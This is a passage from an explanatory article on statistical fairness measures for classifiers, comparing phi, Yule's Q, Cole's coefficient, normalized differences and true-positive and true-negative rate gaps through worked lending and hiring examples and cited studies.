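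Cole's coefficient, C, which the ecologist Lamont Cole proposed in 1949, divides the covariance by the absolute value of the largest covariance possible in the same direction. In the loan example, the covariance is −0.035, and it would be −0.19 if the bank approved the same number of people but no women. C is therefore −0.035 / 0.19 ≈ −0.18. Dividing φ by the absolute value of its limit gives the same result, −0.144 / 0.783 ≈ −0.18.

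When women have the lower selection rate and there are at least as many men as approvals, C equals the women's selection rate divided by the overall rate, minus 1. For the loans, 0.31 / 0.38 − 1 ≈ −0.18, so the women's selection rate is about 18% below the overall rate.

The make-up of the applicant pool affects the measures differently. The table compares the original loan example with the earlier variant in which women are 10% of the applicants but the selection rates are the same.

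| | Women are 50% | Women are 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| φ | −0.144 | −0.085 |
| Yule's Q | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Cole's coefficient | −0.18 | −0.29 |

The gap and Q depend only on the two selection rates, so they stay the same. As the share of women falls, φ shrinks, while C grows because the overall rate moves closer to the men's rate and further above the women's.

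Pohle and colleagues recommend both Q and C, but the two can give different values. Q tends to be higher than C when both events are rare, as with most of the harder drugs in the survey. An auditor who replaces φ therefore still has to choose a measure and explain what it means.

### Normalising the selection-rate gap

Fairness researchers arrived at a similar correction independently. Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, points out that a classifier's selection-rate gap changes with its threshold even if its ranking of the applicants does not. At either extreme, when it accepts everyone or no one, the gap is zero. Žliobaitė therefore divides the gap by the largest gap possible at the same overall selection rate, which would occur if every man had priority over every woman:

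normalized difference = (men's rate − women's rate) / d_max

d_max = min( q / (1 − π), (1 − q) / π )

In the loan example, d_max is 0.38 / 0.5 = 0.76, so the normalized difference is 0.14 / 0.76 ≈ 0.18. This is Cole's coefficient with the opposite sign.

Cole's coefficient and the normalized difference no longer match when women have the higher selection rate, because the normalized difference is still divided by d_max, the largest possible gap in favour of men. Suppose women are 10% of the applicants and the bank approves all of the women and none of the men. Cole's coefficient is 1, but the normalized difference is −1 / 0.111 = −9. Žliobaitė's survey gives −1 as the limit for reverse discrimination, which holds only if d_max is the same in both directions.

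Žliobaitė's survey compares the normalized difference with the mean difference, which for yes-or-no decisions is the gap in selection rates. Each simulated data set has 10,000 people with random scores and random group membership. Žliobaitė then takes a chosen share of these people and reassigns group membership among them so that the favoured group has the highest scores within that share. Doing this to half the people counts as 50% discrimination. The people with the top scores in the whole data set then receive the positive label, up to the chosen selection rate. The results are averages over 100 runs for each combination of group sizes, selection rate and level of discrimination.

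The normalized difference recovered the chosen level of discrimination across different balances of groups and labels. The mean difference rose with discrimination but also depended heavily on those balances. When 90% of people belonged to the protected group and 90% received the positive label, the mean difference was close to zero even at nearly full discrimination, because the largest possible gap (d_max) in that case is only 0.11. Žliobaitė recommends the normalized difference in general, but accepts the mean difference when groups and labels are roughly balanced.

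The simulations show how far an ordinary gap can shrink in an unbalanced pool. They are weaker evidence that the normalized difference is the right measure, because its success follows from how discrimination is defined in them. If half the people are in strict group order and the other half in random order, the expected gap is half the largest possible gap, so dividing by the largest gap must give 50%.

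Žliobaitė did not include φ, but the same reasoning applies to it. At 50% discrimination, φ would be half its limit. That is about −0.17 if women were 10% of applicants and the bank approved half of everyone, and about −0.06 if women were 90% of applicants and the bank approved 90% of everyone.

### The case for φ

The square of φ is the share of the variation in decisions across the whole pool that is associated with sex. This share is meaningful whether or not it can reach 100%. The criticism depends on the assumption that a measure should reach its extreme whenever a group is completely excluded, which φ does not need to do to measure this share.

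In *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021) measure statistical parity with a Sobol' index, which equals φ² for two groups and a yes-or-no decision. The index comes from engineering, where analysts use it to find out which inputs account for most of the variation in a complex model's output. *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML* squares its correlations for the same reason, and argues that a single number is easier for non-technical people, such as a jury, to understand.

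φ² is a share of the variance, so it should depend on group sizes. Shilova and colleagues defend weighting each group by its size, arguing that this reflects the group's impact on the population. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are women, and the bank approves 500 men and no women. φ² is 0.11, so 11% of the variance in the bank's decisions is associated with sex. The other 89% is variation among the men, 400 of whom the bank refuses. These shares correctly describe the applicant pool as a whole.

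φ², the share of the variance in predictions that sex accounts for, is a poor description of what happens to the women. If they were 1% of the applicants, excluding all of them would account for only 1% of the variance, and an auditor who looked only at φ² might dismiss it. Anti-discrimination rules often exist to protect small groups, and for that purpose selection rates, or a measure like Cole's coefficient, are more informative.

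Q and C have the opposite weakness. They reach their extreme as soon as one cell is empty, so they can exaggerate the difference when the cell next to it is almost empty too. If a bank approves one of 1,000 men and none of 1,000 women, both measures are −1, the same as if it had approved every man. φ (−0.02) and the selection-rate gap (−0.001) better reflect how little the decisions differ.

The choice also depends on whether the selection rate is fixed. An employer with only 20 interview slots cannot interview more applicants, so it makes sense to compare its decisions with the worst it could have done with 20 slots. A bank that sets its own threshold chooses its selection rate, but normalising treats that rate as fixed.

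An auditor can avoid most misreadings by reporting φ together with its attainable range and the two selection rates. For the loan classifier, φ is −0.144, its attainable range is −0.78 to +0.78, and the selection rates are 31% for women and 45% for men.

φ can rank two disparities in the opposite order from the gap. In the photographs that Vasquez and colleagues analysed, the gap between the groups is larger for "lawman" (0.061) than for "nurse" (0.037), but φ is larger for "nurse" (0.121 against 0.099, ignoring signs). The groups are the same in both cases, but far fewer people in the photographs are nurses than lawmen, and a given gap produces a larger φ when the label is rare.

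### Comparing φ for predictions with φ for true labels

If the true labels are available, an auditor can also compute φ between sex and those labels, to check whether the classifier's decisions are more or less closely associated with sex than the actual outcomes are.

In the loan example, sex is less strongly associated with the classifier's approvals than with repayment in the data. The value of φ is −0.144 for approval and −0.204 for repayment, Q is −0.29 and −0.40, and C is −0.18 and −0.25.

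Errors that fall evenly on both sexes weaken the association between sex and the decision, so a φ closer to zero does not necessarily mean the bank has done better. Tossing a coin for each applicant would also bring φ close to zero. Even when φ is the same for approval and repayment, error rates can differ between the sexes. Suppose the bank approved exactly the 500 men who would repay, and also 300 women, of whom only 150 would repay. φ would be −0.204 for both approval and repayment, but the bank would have approved every man who would repay and only half of the women who would.

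The comparison can also go wrong if the classifier assigns more or fewer positive labels than the data contain. Žliobaitė trained a logistic regression model on half of Adult, a census data set, to predict high income without using sex as an input. In the data, 24.7% of people had a high income, and the men's rate was 19.9 percentage points above the women's. On the other half, the model predicted a high income for only 20.1% of people, and the gap between the men's and women's predicted rates was 17.6 points.

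The gap had narrowed, but the normalized difference rose from 54.4% to 59.6%, and Žliobaitė concludes that the model amplified the discrimination in the data. However, φ, calculated from the same figures, fell by about 5%. Whether the model appears to increase or reduce discrimination therefore depends on the measure, and a small change in φ is not enough to determine which it did when the two selection rates differ this much.

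Removing the association from the labels may not remove it from the predictions. Xiao and colleagues bring φ in the training labels to zero by changing the recorded group of some people. In the loan data, their method would pick a random third of the men who would repay and record them as women. Other features can still act as proxies for sex, so a second version of the method searches for a value of φ that compensates for them instead of aiming for zero. On average, the method reduced the selection-rate gap in the predictions by 46.9% when applied to one protected attribute at a time.

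The comparison also treats the true labels as a fair standard, an assumption that *Normalise for Fairness* avoids. If the labels record the hiring decisions of managers who preferred men, a classifier with the same φ as the labels has reproduced their preference.

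## What do differences in true-positive and true-negative rates measure?

The TPR gap and the TNR gap measure how a classifier's predictions differ between women and men who have the same true label. In lending, the TPR gap is the difference between women's and men's approval rates among applicants who would repay, and the TNR gap is the difference between their refusal rates among applicants who would not. The TNR gap is the false-positive-rate gap with its sign reversed.

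Together, the two gaps can distinguish a classifier that is less accurate for women from one that approves women too readily or too rarely. φ can't, because it is calculated without the true labels. However, errors in those labels can make the gaps misleading.

### The same chance for people with the same true label

Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity as a TPR gap of zero. The moral claim behind it is that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their sex. Equalized odds also requires a TNR gap of zero, which extends the claim to people who would default. A classifier that predicted repayment perfectly would have neither gap, but in the loan example its φ would be −0.204.

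Hardt and colleagues object that equal selection rates don't protect qualified people. A bank could choose carefully among men and carelessly among women and still approve the same percentage of each. This can easily happen if the bank has little data on women. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) shows that a smaller selection-rate gap doesn't even determine which group has the higher true-positive rate.

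One kind of error may matter more than the other. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) suggest that a court assessing defendants before trial might require only equal false-positive rates, because jailing an innocent person is worse than releasing a guilty one. For loans, they suggest equal false-negative rates (a TPR gap of zero), so that deserving applicants from one group aren't refused more often than those from another.

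Equalising the rates can reduce a lender's profit. Hardt and colleagues analysed 301,536 US credit scores and found that, with a single cut-off for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not. They calculated that a lender would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit with equal TPRs across racial groups, 80.2% with equalized odds, and 69.8% with equal selection rates.

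Some critics reject the moral claim itself. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning: against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, argues that a group's false-positive rate is not the risk of error that any member of the group faces. Suppose a bank accurately estimates each applicant's chance of repaying as either 80% or 20%, and approves everyone at 80%. If 500 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women have the higher estimate, the outcomes are:

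| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 320 | |
| Approved among them | 400 (80%) | 160 (50%) | −0.30 |
| Would not repay | 500 | 680 | |
| Refused among them | 400 (80%) | 640 (94%) | +0.14 |

Both gaps are large even though the bank applies the same rule to everyone and each refusal has the same 20% chance of being a mistake. They arise because fewer women have the higher estimate.

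*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that a group's false-positive rate can fall even when the same people bear the errors. In the original loan example, suppose 700 more women apply who would clearly default, and the bank refuses them all. Women's false-positive rate drops from 10% to 5% and the TNR gap rises from 0 to +0.05, although the bank's decisions about the first 1,000 women do not change.

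Hardt and colleagues base their answer on who should bear the burden of uncertainty. In the table, half of the women who would repay don't get a loan because the bank can't tell them apart from women who would default. Requiring equal rates shifts some of that burden to the bank, which then has a reason to collect better information about women. Whether the gaps are unfair therefore depends partly on whether one thinks the bank owes applicants that effort, or only consistent use of the information it has.

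### Accuracy and lean

The signs of the two gaps show what kind of difference there is between the sexes. In the loan example, the bank's decisions about women differ in each row below, while the men's TPR stays at 80% and their TNR at 90%.

| Women who would repay: approved | Women who would not: refused | TPR gap | TNR gap | TPR gap − TNR gap | TPR gap + TNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 of 300 (85%) | 665 of 700 (95%) | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.10 |
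| 210 of 300 (70%) | 560 of 700 (80%) | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 270 of 300 (90%) | 560 of 700 (80%) | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 225 of 300 (75%) | 665 of 700 (95%) | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.10 | 0 |

The classifier is more accurate for women when both gaps are positive and less accurate for them when both are negative. If the TPR gap is positive and the TNR gap is negative, it approves women more often than men, both among applicants who would repay and among those who would not. If the signs are reversed, it approves women less often than men in both groups.

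The TPR gap minus the TNR gap measures the classifier's lean toward approving women. It equals the TPR gap plus the false-positive-rate gap, so it adds women's extra chance of approval among people who would repay to their extra chance among people who would not. The sum of the TPR and TNR gaps measures the difference in accuracy between women and men. It is twice the difference in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and the TNR.

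Two groups can have the same balanced accuracy but different shares of correct decisions. In the original loan example both gaps are zero, but the bank is right about 87% of the women and 85% of the men. This is because the bank is better at identifying people who would default than people who would repay, and a larger share of the women would default.

Most real classifiers have both a lean and an accuracy difference. If the TPR gap were −0.20 and the TNR gap +0.05, the lean would be −0.25 and the accuracy difference −0.15. The classifier would lean towards refusing women and also be less accurate for them.

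A bank can change how far its decisions lean towards one sex by moving the cut-off score for that sex. A lower cut-off for women approves more women who would repay and more who would not, so their TPR rises and their TNR falls. Moving the cut-off cannot raise both rates. If both rates are higher for one sex, the scores therefore separate good and bad risks better for that sex. Equalized odds then forces the lender to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to classify, which is why it cost more than equal opportunity in the credit-score study.

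Crowley, Parkin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care*, found TPR and TNR gaps with opposite signs in data on 26,820 children in Wales. The two models they audited had a higher TPR for boys and a higher TNR for girls, so they were more likely to predict a problem for a boy than for a girl with the same recorded outcome. Such a model is meant to direct children to help, so the girls are worse off. Crowley and colleagues attribute part of the difference to base rates, since 21.3% of the boys and 18.4% of the girls had a recorded problem, but they consider model bias a likely factor too. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, by contrast, a pneumonia detector did worse for women on both rates, although the TPR gap was small enough to be due to chance.

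### Combining the gaps into one number

Many studies reduce the two gaps to a single figure. Fairlearn's "equalized odds difference" is, by default, the larger of the absolute differences in TPR and false-positive rate. It is 0.10 both for the classifier in the second row of the table, which is less accurate for women, and for the one in the third row, which leans towards approving them. It would also be 0.10 if one gap were 0.10 and the other zero. Fairlearn can instead return the mean of the two absolute differences, which also has no sign to show direction.

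*AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper on IBM's AIF360 toolkit, describes an "average odds difference", which is the average of the signed TPR and false-positive-rate gaps, or half the lean. The paper interprets a value of zero as equal benefit for both groups. But the value is zero in the second row of the table, where the bank wrongly refuses 30% of the women who would repay and only 20% of the men who would. *FairBalance* (2021) points out that equalized odds holds if both the average odds difference and the TPR gap are zero, so reporting both solves this problem.

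The unsigned maximum is still common. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) averages it over 120 prediction tasks built from US census data, with sex, age or race as the protected attribute. For TabPFNv2.5, one of the two most accurate models, the average was 0.145, compared with 0.098 for the TPR gap alone. The false-positive-rate gap must therefore have been larger than the TPR gap in some tasks, but the averages don't show which group was worse off.

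Chance errors can also inflate the maximum, because it ignores the sign of each difference, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury* uses the maximum in an audit with only 13 reinjuries among women, where one more correctly predicted reinjury would raise women's TPR by almost 8 percentage points.

With more than two classes, there are more gaps to combine, because each class has its own TPR gap. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence of each biography, which named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. The TPR gap for surgeons is the share of female surgeons the classifier labels as surgeons, minus the same share for male surgeons.

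The table shows how four ways of combining gaps work for just two occupations.

| Gaps | Average with signs | Average without signs | Root mean square | Maximum without signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 and +0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| −0.20 and 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Signed gaps can average to zero when women do worse in one occupation and men do worse in another. Averaging the absolute gaps avoids this, but it can't distinguish two moderate gaps from one large gap. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, prefer the root mean square (the square root of the average squared gap) because it gives more weight to large gaps. They also report the maximum gap for worst-case analysis. All four measures treat occupations equally regardless of size, so the 1,406 rappers in the data count as much as the 118,400 professors.

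Romanov and colleagues also used the root mean square on Adult, where the two classes are high income and everyone else. The TPR for "everyone else" is the TNR for high income, so the measure combines the TPR gap and the TNR gap. For sex, the root mean square was 0.299 and the maximum 0.303 before any correction, so both gaps were about 0.30. Because these figures omit the signs of the gaps, they don't show whether the classifier was much less accurate for one sex or much more likely to predict high income for one sex in both classes.

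TNR gaps look tiny when there are many classes. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, averaged the unsigned gaps over the same 28 occupations and got 0.091 for the TPR and 0.0031 for the TNR. Their classifier mislabelled about 18% of the biographies, but each mistake is a false positive for only one occupation. Almost everyone else in the data counts as a negative for that occupation, so the average false-positive rate is below 1%. A gap of 0.0031 is large relative to that rate.

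### Correlating the gaps with the share of women

De-Arteaga and colleagues also correlated each occupation's TPR gap with the share of women in that occupation, across the 28 occupations. This correlation, which is not φ, was between 0.82 and 0.86 for their three types of classifier. When they removed names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, it was still between 0.71 and 0.74. The classifiers tended to recognise women better than men in occupations with many women, and the reverse in occupations with many men.

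Such a pattern can make existing imbalances worse. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. One classifier correctly identified 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male surgeons. Out of 1,000 surgeons, that is about 80 of 146 women and 606 of 854 men, so women were only 11.6% of the surgeons it identified. If a recruiter drew the next pool of candidates from these people and the rates stayed the same, women's share of the surgeons identified would fall to about 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds, with gaps that depended on the current share of women, and the under-represented sex's share kept falling.

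φ correlates sex with a predicted label across people, so "surgeon" would have its own φ, calculated from every biography in the data. The correlation in *Bias in Bios* has one data point per occupation, and it describes the pattern of the gaps instead of their size. Halving every gap would leave it unchanged. So would subtracting 0.10 from every gap, even though women would then do worse in every occupation than before. A value of 0.85 therefore doesn't show how large the gaps are, or whether women do worse than men overall.

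The pattern may not hold in other fields. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested it on classifiers that diagnose diseases from chest X-rays, using each group's share of the patients with a given diagnosis. Of 33 correlations for different groups and data sets, only six were statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests, all for age or race groups. This is weak evidence against a pattern for sex, because each data set had at most 14 diagnoses, so a correlation had to be close to 0.8 to be significant. In one data set, women had a lower TPR than men for 10 of 13 diseases, a broad disadvantage that the correlation is not designed to detect.

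### When the true labels are wrong

The main objection to both gaps is that they are calculated as if the recorded labels were correct. Suppose the counts in the loan example came instead from an employer who uses a classifier to choose people for interviews, and the "true" label is a manager's record of whether each applicant was qualified. The records show that 500 of the 1,000 men and 300 of the 1,000 women were qualified, but managers wrongly recorded another 200 qualified women as unqualified, so 500 women were actually qualified.

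Suppose also that the classifier relies on ratings by the same managers, so it selects 10% of these 200 women, the same rate as for everyone else recorded as unqualified.

| | Using the records | Using real qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified women selected | 240 of 300 (80%) | 260 of 500 (52%) |
| Qualified men selected | 400 of 500 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| TPR gap | 0 | −0.28 |
| Unqualified women rejected | 630 of 700 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
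| Unqualified men rejected | 450 of 500 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| TNR gap | 0 | 0 |

The classifier rejects almost half of the qualified women, but an auditor with only the records would wrongly conclude that it satisfies equalized odds.

Wrong labels can also make a fair classifier look biased. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, define label bias as a process that changes some people's labels with a probability that depends only on their true label and their group. In this example, it would record a random 40% of the qualified women, 200 people, as unqualified. Because these women would resemble the other qualified women, a classifier that selected 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people would select 160 of them. Those 160 would appear in the records as false positives. Women's TNR would appear to be 70% and the TNR gap −0.20, so the classifier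 would seem to favour women. An employer who tried to correct this apparent bias would start rejecting more qualified women than qualified men.

Favier and colleagues cite a real example of label bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in US health care. An algorithm used health costs as a stand-in for health needs, although the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Black patients were therefore sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. Crowley and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their data, which include only the mental health problems that services identified. If services miss more problems in girls than in boys, the true TPR gap could be larger than the measured one.

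φ avoids this problem because it doesn't use the labels. It is −0.144 for the employer who rejects almost half of the qualified women, and 0 for the fair classifier that only looks biased. Both results point in the right direction, but only because equal numbers of women and men were really qualified. φ is also −0.144 for the original loan classifier, which has correct labels and no gaps. Without the labels, φ can't distinguish an employer who rejects qualified women from a bank that refuses women who would default.

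φ can also miss unequal treatment entirely. In an invented example by Zafar and colleagues, a classifier decides which of three men and three women the police should stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. Two of the men and two of the women have one. The classifier picks two people of each sex, so φ is zero. It is right about all three men, but it picks the unarmed woman and misses one of the armed women.

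Zafar and colleagues recommend comparing error rates when the correct decisions are reliably known, and selection rates when the labels come from past decisions that may be biased.

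## When do the correlation and the rate differences disagree?

φ and the error-rate gaps disagree for two reasons. If women and men have different base rates, an accurate classifier approves one sex more often even when it treats people with the same true label alike. The TPR and TNR gaps can also cancel out, because a bank that wrongly refuses more women than men may also wrongly approve more women than men. One equation covers both reasons and shows how much each contributes to φ.

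### Splitting the selection-rate gap into three parts

A group's selection rate depends on its base rate b and its two accuracy rates. The bank approves a share TPR of the people who would repay and a share 1 − TNR of those who would not, so

selection rate = b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR)

It helps to write J for TPR + TNR − 1. This is the approval rate among people who would repay minus the approval rate among people who would not. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that draws lots. The formula then becomes

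selection rate = (1 − TNR) + b × J

Now subtract the men's selection rate from the women's. The difference in 1 − TNR is the TNR gap with its sign reversed. The difference in b × J can be split exactly, using simple averages of the women's and men's values (marked with a bar):

b_w J_w − b_m J_m = b̄ × (J_w − J_m) + J̄ × (b_w − b_m)

Because the difference in J is the TPR gap plus the TNR gap, the result is

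selection-rate gap = b̄ × TPR gap − (1 − b̄) × TNR gap + J̄ × base-rate gap

where J̄ = mean TPR + mean TNR − 1. Multiplying everything by the scale factor √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))) gives φ.

The TPR gap affects only people who would repay, so it is weighted by their average share, b̄. The TNR gap affects everyone else, and it has a minus sign because a higher TNR means more refusals. The last term is the part of the base-rate gap that carries over into the classifier's decisions. That is all of the gap for a perfect classifier, none of it for a lottery, and 70% of it for the loan classifier, since J̄ = 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7.

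When positive cases are rare, φ can be close to zero despite a large TPR gap, because that gap gets little weight. Suppose 20 of 1,000 women and 20 of 1,000 men have a disease, and a screening test finds 18 of the men but only 8 of the women. It also wrongly flags 98 healthy people of each sex. The TPR gap is −0.50, but the test flags 106 women and 116 men, so the selection-rate gap is −0.01 and φ is about −0.016.

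The split is exact but not unique. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* proves a version that weights the error-rate gaps by one group's base rate and the base-rate gap by the other group's J. Swapping the groups can change the sizes of the parts but not their total. Using simple averages of the two groups' values avoids having to choose an order, but a statement such as "two thirds of the gap comes from base rates" still depends partly on the choice to average.

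### Four classifiers compared

Each classifier below decides on 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

| Classifier | Base rate (women / men) | TPR (women / men) | TNR (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loan example | 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Less accurate for women | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.80 |
| Leans against women | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.75 |
| Too many approvals for women | 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.90 |

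The next table applies the equation to them.

| Classifier | TPR gap | TNR gap | Part from TPR gap | Part from TNR gap | Part from base rates | Selection-rate gap | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loan example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.144 |
| Less accurate for women | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leans against women | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
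| Too many approvals for women | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 |

In the original loan example, φ comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

The classifier that is less accurate for women approves 500 people of each sex, so φ is zero. But it refuses 150 women who would repay, compared with 100 men, and approves 150 women who would default, compared with 100 men. The 50 extra wrongful approvals offset the 50 extra wrongful refusals, which keeps the number of approvals equal. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* shows that even with equal base rates and equal selection rates, the TPR gap can take any value from −1 to 1. At one extreme, a bank with a φ of zero approves exactly the women who would repay and exactly the men who would default.

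For the classifier that leans against women, both measures show a disadvantage for women. It approves 450 women and 550 men. It classifies 80% of each sex correctly, so the disparity comes only from the direction of its mistakes. When half of each sex would repay, φ depends on that direction and not on any difference in accuracy between the sexes.

In the last row, the two reasons for disagreement offset each other. Fewer women than men would repay, which lowers women's selection rate, but the bank wrongly approves 210 women and only 50 men, which raises it. The bank approves 450 of each, so φ is zero. If the positive label were a suspicion of fraud instead of a loan approval, the same counts would mean that investigators suspected 210 innocent women and 50 innocent men, and φ would still be zero.

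In most data, the TPR gap, the TNR gap and the base rates all contribute to the selection-rate gap. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives an invented example of 60 "orange" and 40 "blue" loan applicants, in which the model approves 36 orange applicants and 12 blue ones. The selection-rate gap, blue minus orange, is −0.30. From the paper's counts, the TPR gap contributes about −0.18, the TNR gap −0.08 and the base rates −0.04. Unlike in the original loan example, most of the selection-rate gap would remain if the base rates were equal.

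### Why all three can rarely be zero

The equation also shows when φ and both gaps can be zero together. If φ is zero, the selection-rate gap is zero. If the TPR and TNR gaps are zero too, all that remains is

0 = J̄ × base-rate gap

One of the two factors must therefore be zero. Either women and men have the same base rate, or J̄ is zero, which means that the bank approves the same share of people who would default as of people who would repay, and the classifier is no better than chance.

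Garg and colleagues prove the same result and conclude that satisfying both requirements with unequal base rates is possible but not particularly useful. A version of the result also holds for scores. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) credits Barocas and colleagues with showing that a score can meet both independence and separation only if it is useless for predicting the true label or the groups have equal base rates.

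Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if two groups have equal selection rates, their error rates must add up to at least the gap between their base rates. This is because a group's error rate can't be smaller than the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. For example, if 30% of women would repay and the bank approves 40% of women, at least 10% of its decisions about women are wrong.

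For the loan applicants, the two error rates must therefore add up to at least 20%. A bank that knew who would repay could reach this minimum by approving 400 of the 500 men who would repay, all 300 women who would repay, and 100 women who would not. φ would then be zero, but the TPR gap would be +0.20 and the TNR gap about −0.14. So even the most accurate way of equalising the selection rates creates differences between men and women with the same true label.

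The minimum doesn't depend on the size of the groups, and Zhao and Gordon point out that overall error can be low even when the error for a minority group is large. Suppose women are 1% of applicants, and a bank approves 50% of each sex and predicts perfectly for men. At least 20% of its decisions about women are wrong, but these mistakes can be as few as 0.2% of all its decisions.

### The mortgage example

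Bargh and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with a hypothetical bank that receives 8,000 mortgage applications, 2,000 from young workers and 6,000 from experienced workers. The bank uses a classifier to choose which applications to investigate in detail. Only 10% of the young workers would repay on time, compared with 33% of the experienced workers. The table shows four ways the classifier could operate.

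| | TPR (young / experienced) | False-positive rate (young / experienced) | Selection rate (young / experienced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.43 |
| C | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| D | 0.80 / 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.35 / 0.35 |

Only A has both equal selection rates and equal error rates, and it amounts to a lottery. It selects 2,400 applicants, of whom 27.5% would repay, the same share as among all 8,000. B has equal error rates, but φ is about −0.08 if young workers are coded as 1. C and D have equal selection rates, and therefore φ = 0, but their error rates are unequal. Under C, the bank selects 600 young workers, and 460 of them would not repay on time.

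Bargh and colleagues explain the conflict with a graph that has the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. For a group with base rate b, all the points that produce a given selection rate s lie on a straight line:

TPR = s / b − ((1 − b) / b) × false-positive rate

At a selection rate of 0.30, the line for experienced workers falls by 2 for every step of 1 to the right, and the line for young workers falls by 9. Because their slopes differ, the lines cross only once, where the TPR and the false-positive rate are both 0.30. If the groups have the same selection rate and the same error rates, both must be at that crossing, which always lies on the diagonal where the TPR equals the false-positive rate. Any classifier better than chance lies above the diagonal, so if it selects both groups at the same rate, their error rates must differ.

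The correlation (φ) and the rate differences can disagree even if the classifier never uses the protected attribute and works equally well for both groups, because the disagreement depends on who applies. Bargh and colleagues therefore think it is not enough to check a model only during training and testing. If a bank moved the same model to a region with different repayment rates, φ could change.

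They recommend checking whether base rates differ before enforcing equal selection rates or drawing conclusions from them. They consider equal selection rates irrelevant in settings such as court judgments, where equal error rates may be the only requirement. An organisation that needs both equal selection rates and equal error rates has to select at random or wait for society to remove the causes of the difference in base rates. They also note that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing selection rates for profiling algorithms, in a framework that doesn't explicitly mention error rates.

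The advice is hardest to follow where it matters most, because auditors without true labels can't calculate base rates. However, Bargh and colleagues suggest that even an estimate of a possible difference can help, and the equation supports this in two ways:

- If φ is zero but the base rates differ, any classifier better than chance must have a TPR gap, a TNR gap or both. In this case φ = 0 is evidence of unequal error rates.
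- If the selection-rate gap is larger than the base-rate gap, error rates must also be unequal, because a classifier can't pass on more than the whole base-rate gap. With a selection-rate gap of −0.14 and a base-rate gap of −0.05, at least −0.09 must come from the TPR and TNR gaps.

Both inferences depend on the true base rates, so an estimate from biased records could make either of them wrong.

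### Reducing one gap can reverse another

When base rates differ, a developer who pushes the selection-rate gap towards zero creates disparities within segments of the population that cancel out on average. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, consider such cancellation rare in practice, which may be true of classifiers that nobody has adjusted.

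*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* shows this happening on the Adult census data. The study trained logistic regression models and small neural networks to predict high income without using sex as an input. The training data included slightly altered inputs to make the predictions less sensitive to such changes. Some models also had one of five limits on the difference between the sexes' average predicted probabilities. The table shows averages over three runs on unaltered test data, with signs changed to women minus men.

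| Limit | Logistic regression: selection-rate gap | Logistic regression: TPR gap | Neural network: selection-rate gap | Neural network: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Loosest | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Second loosest | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.13 | +0.03 |
| Middle | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| Second tightest | −0.07 | +0.07 | −0.08 | +0.14 |
| Tightest | −0.01 | +0.18 | −0.04 | +0.22 |

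As the limit tightens, the selection-rate gap shrinks steadily, and φ must approach zero with it. The TPR gap also shrinks at first, but then changes sign and grows. Under the tightest limit, φ for the logistic regression would be close to its ideal value of zero, although the model correctly classifies high-earning women much more often than high-earning men.

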